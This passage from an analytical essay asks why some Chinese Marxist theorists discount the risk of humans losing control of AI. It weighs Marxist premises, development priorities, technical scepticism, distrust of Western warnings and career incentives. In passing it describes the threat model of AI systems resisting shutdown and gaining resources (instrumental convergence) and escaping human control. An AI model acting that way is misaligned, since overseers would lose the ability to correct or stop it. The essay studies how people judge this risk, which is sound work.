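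Villarreal also borrows the term *remainder humanism* from Leif Weatherby, who writes about language and AI, for the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do. This definition leaves people with less each time machines improve. Zhou Guoping's essay is a clear example, because it advises people to let AI take over where it does better and to treat the rest as the most precious part of being human. Villarreal says the habit is also common among newspaper columnists, so Zhou could have acquired it without Marxism.

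The two essays may differ partly because they draw on different kinds of Marxism. Villarreal begins from structural Marxism, associated with the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who described history as a process without a subject. A Marxist who thinks that structures shape events without anyone intending it has little reason to ask whether AI is a subject before worrying about what it will do. The Chinese writers who rely on the concept of practice begin with purposeful human activity, so they naturally ask first whether AI is a subject. If Marxist philosophy does affect how people judge the danger, which tradition they follow probably matters more than whether they are Marxists.

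### Priority for development

A government that wants growth from AI has an obvious motive to play down reasons for delay. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions. Writing about China's new AI safety body, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes experts who seem genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but says that safety became a policy priority only as secondary to faster growth.

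The Fudan report shows how strong this priority is. Yang and colleagues fear superintelligence more than almost any other Chinese philosophers do, yet they say their work on AI ethics is ultimately meant to help make China a leading power in science and technology. They even sort ethical questions by whether raising them would hinder innovation, fit with it or promote it.

Part of the explanation may be historical. Bequelin (2026) argues in *Shooting the Suns* that China's success with science and technology since the late 1970s has given the country a distinctive confidence in progress. The economy grew roughly a hundredfold in about four decades, and most people could see the results in their homes, hospitals and trains. People who lived through this might well expect the next technology to turn out well too.

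This explanation is partly connected to Marxism. Deng Xiaoping justified his policy by calling science and technology a productive force, and "new quality productive forces" continues that line. So Marxism could make people less cautious through its theory of economic growth, independently of the claim that machines can't be subjects. But Mao's government was also Marxist, and it persecuted scientists. Under Deng, the policy and its results changed more than the philosophy did. The firmly anti-communist governments of Japan and South Korea also pursued rapid industrial growth.

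A government that puts development first would recognise the danger, issue guidance and avoid binding rules that slow companies down, which is roughly what China has done. This priority accounts less well for the theorists' views, because an author can argue for building AI quickly while admitting that it might escape control, as Qing Yuan does. It doesn't explain why Wang Weiguang feels able to promise that AI won't escape control.

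### Doubts about the technology

People may also dismiss loss of control because they expect AI to remain too weak to cause it. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One said that Chinese companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money. Several participants reported similar scepticism in Europe, particularly Germany and Britain, where schools of Marxism are an unlikely explanation. The study calls its evidence on international differences speculative, and these participants were describing other people's views.

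A theorist who says that no AI could ever be a subject has no reason to reconsider when the evidence changes, unlike someone who doubts an intelligence explosion on technical grounds.

There is better survey evidence about AI experts in general than about Chinese ones. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose answers fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The Chinese debate has much the same division, but the survey found it without reference to Marxism. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar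 with such ideas.

The Chinese writers who confidently discount loss of control may not have encountered the argument that a system can resist being shut down without having a will of its own. The argument is common in computer science but not in schools of Marxism. If this explains their confidence, the cause is specialisation, and we would expect equally confident papers from literature departments.

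A 2016 survey suggests that Chinese researchers haven't always expected slow progress. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had taken it in the United States. The question was about timing, not control, and the survey is now very old by the field's standards.

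Some leading Chinese scientists do take loss of control seriously. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-led an international report warning that advancing AI could endanger human survival, and that people could lose control of it as it approaches superintelligence.

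Doubt about AI's technical capabilities probably explains part of Yuan's paper, which predates ChatGPT, but it can't explain Wang Weiguang's. Wang accepts that AI can greatly surpass human thought and is still sure that people will be able to control it. Because Wang doesn't rely on AI's limits, the main technical reason for confidence, the philosophical premise seems to matter more in this paper than in the other confident texts.

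### Distrust of Western warnings

Chinese authors have reason to be suspicious when American warnings about AI come alongside restrictions on chip sales to China. After demanding human control in his July speech, Xi complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. TC260 had already listed other countries' export restrictions among the safety risks of AI. Wang Shuixing warns scholars not to follow Western academic language blindly, and Yang Jianlei fears that panic about machines could lead to strategic misjudgements.

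Distrust of the United States doesn't prevent people from believing that AI could be catastrophic. Qing Yuan accuses certain countries of using AI security as a political tool, but also accepts that AI may threaten human survival. A more suspicious reader could conclude that talk of catastrophe is a way to slow China down, and Wittekindt has a similar suspicion of the Western media, rather than of Washington. Distrust may have more effect on what people are willing to do about the warning, since a government that suspects a trap will be slow to agree to limits.

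Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good evidence against the reverse suspicion, held by some Western readers, that Chinese warnings are a show for foreigners. It collects scientists' statements mostly from Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Sheehan and Singer likewise think that the second safety framework was mainly for domestic use. It came out during China's own cybersecurity week, though it could have been held a week for the United Nations General Assembly. A theorist who wants to take loss of control seriously can therefore cite Chinese scientists instead of American ones.

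### Careers in schools of Marxism

Scholars in schools of Marxism need to publish, and applying an established concept to a fashionable topic is a fairly safe way to do it. The claim that AI is not a subject suits this purpose because it can be made in Marx's own words, defends human dignity and offends nobody in authority. A scholar who instead argued that a new kind of subject might take over would have to explain how this would affect the theory of labour, and might have trouble with reviewers.

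This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody seems to have compared the papers that these schools' journals accept with the ones they reject. Weng's paper also shows that a warning can help a career, and that an AI Chernobyl is a respectable subject for somebody who studies security. The Central Party School trains the Party's officials, and the state's social science fund paid for the research under a major project on national security law.

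The theorists also risk little by being wrong. Geopolitechs observes that academic debates about AI governance seem to have had limited influence on recent Chinese policy. A professor who writes that people will surely control AI doesn't have to build the controls or explain, as an engineer would, why a shutdown switch failed.

Events in 2026 make it possible to test whether career incentives or the Marxist premise itself produced the confident papers. Before July, an author could dismiss loss of control without contradicting the Party's leader. Since then Xi has called for measures against it, and *Qiushi* has printed a warning about human survival. If incentives explain the confidence, authors in schools of Marxism should soon start to warn about loss of control, while still saying that AI is not a subject. If the premise explains it, they should continue to discount the risk. Journals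 publish slowly, so papers written after Xi's speech may not appear in large numbers until 2027 or 2028.

A survey could distinguish sooner between Marxist premises and technical doubt as explanations. Researchers could ask philosophers of science and professors of Marxism at the same Chinese universities whether AI can be a subject, how capable they expect it to become and how likely people are to lose control of it. If the two groups expected equally capable AI but the professors of Marxism were much more confident about control, that would count against technical doubt. If the gap disappeared among people who gave the same answer on whether AI can be a subject, the premise that it cannot would be the most likely cause. The answers would have to be anonymous, because otherwise the survey might measure what respondents thought it was safe to say.
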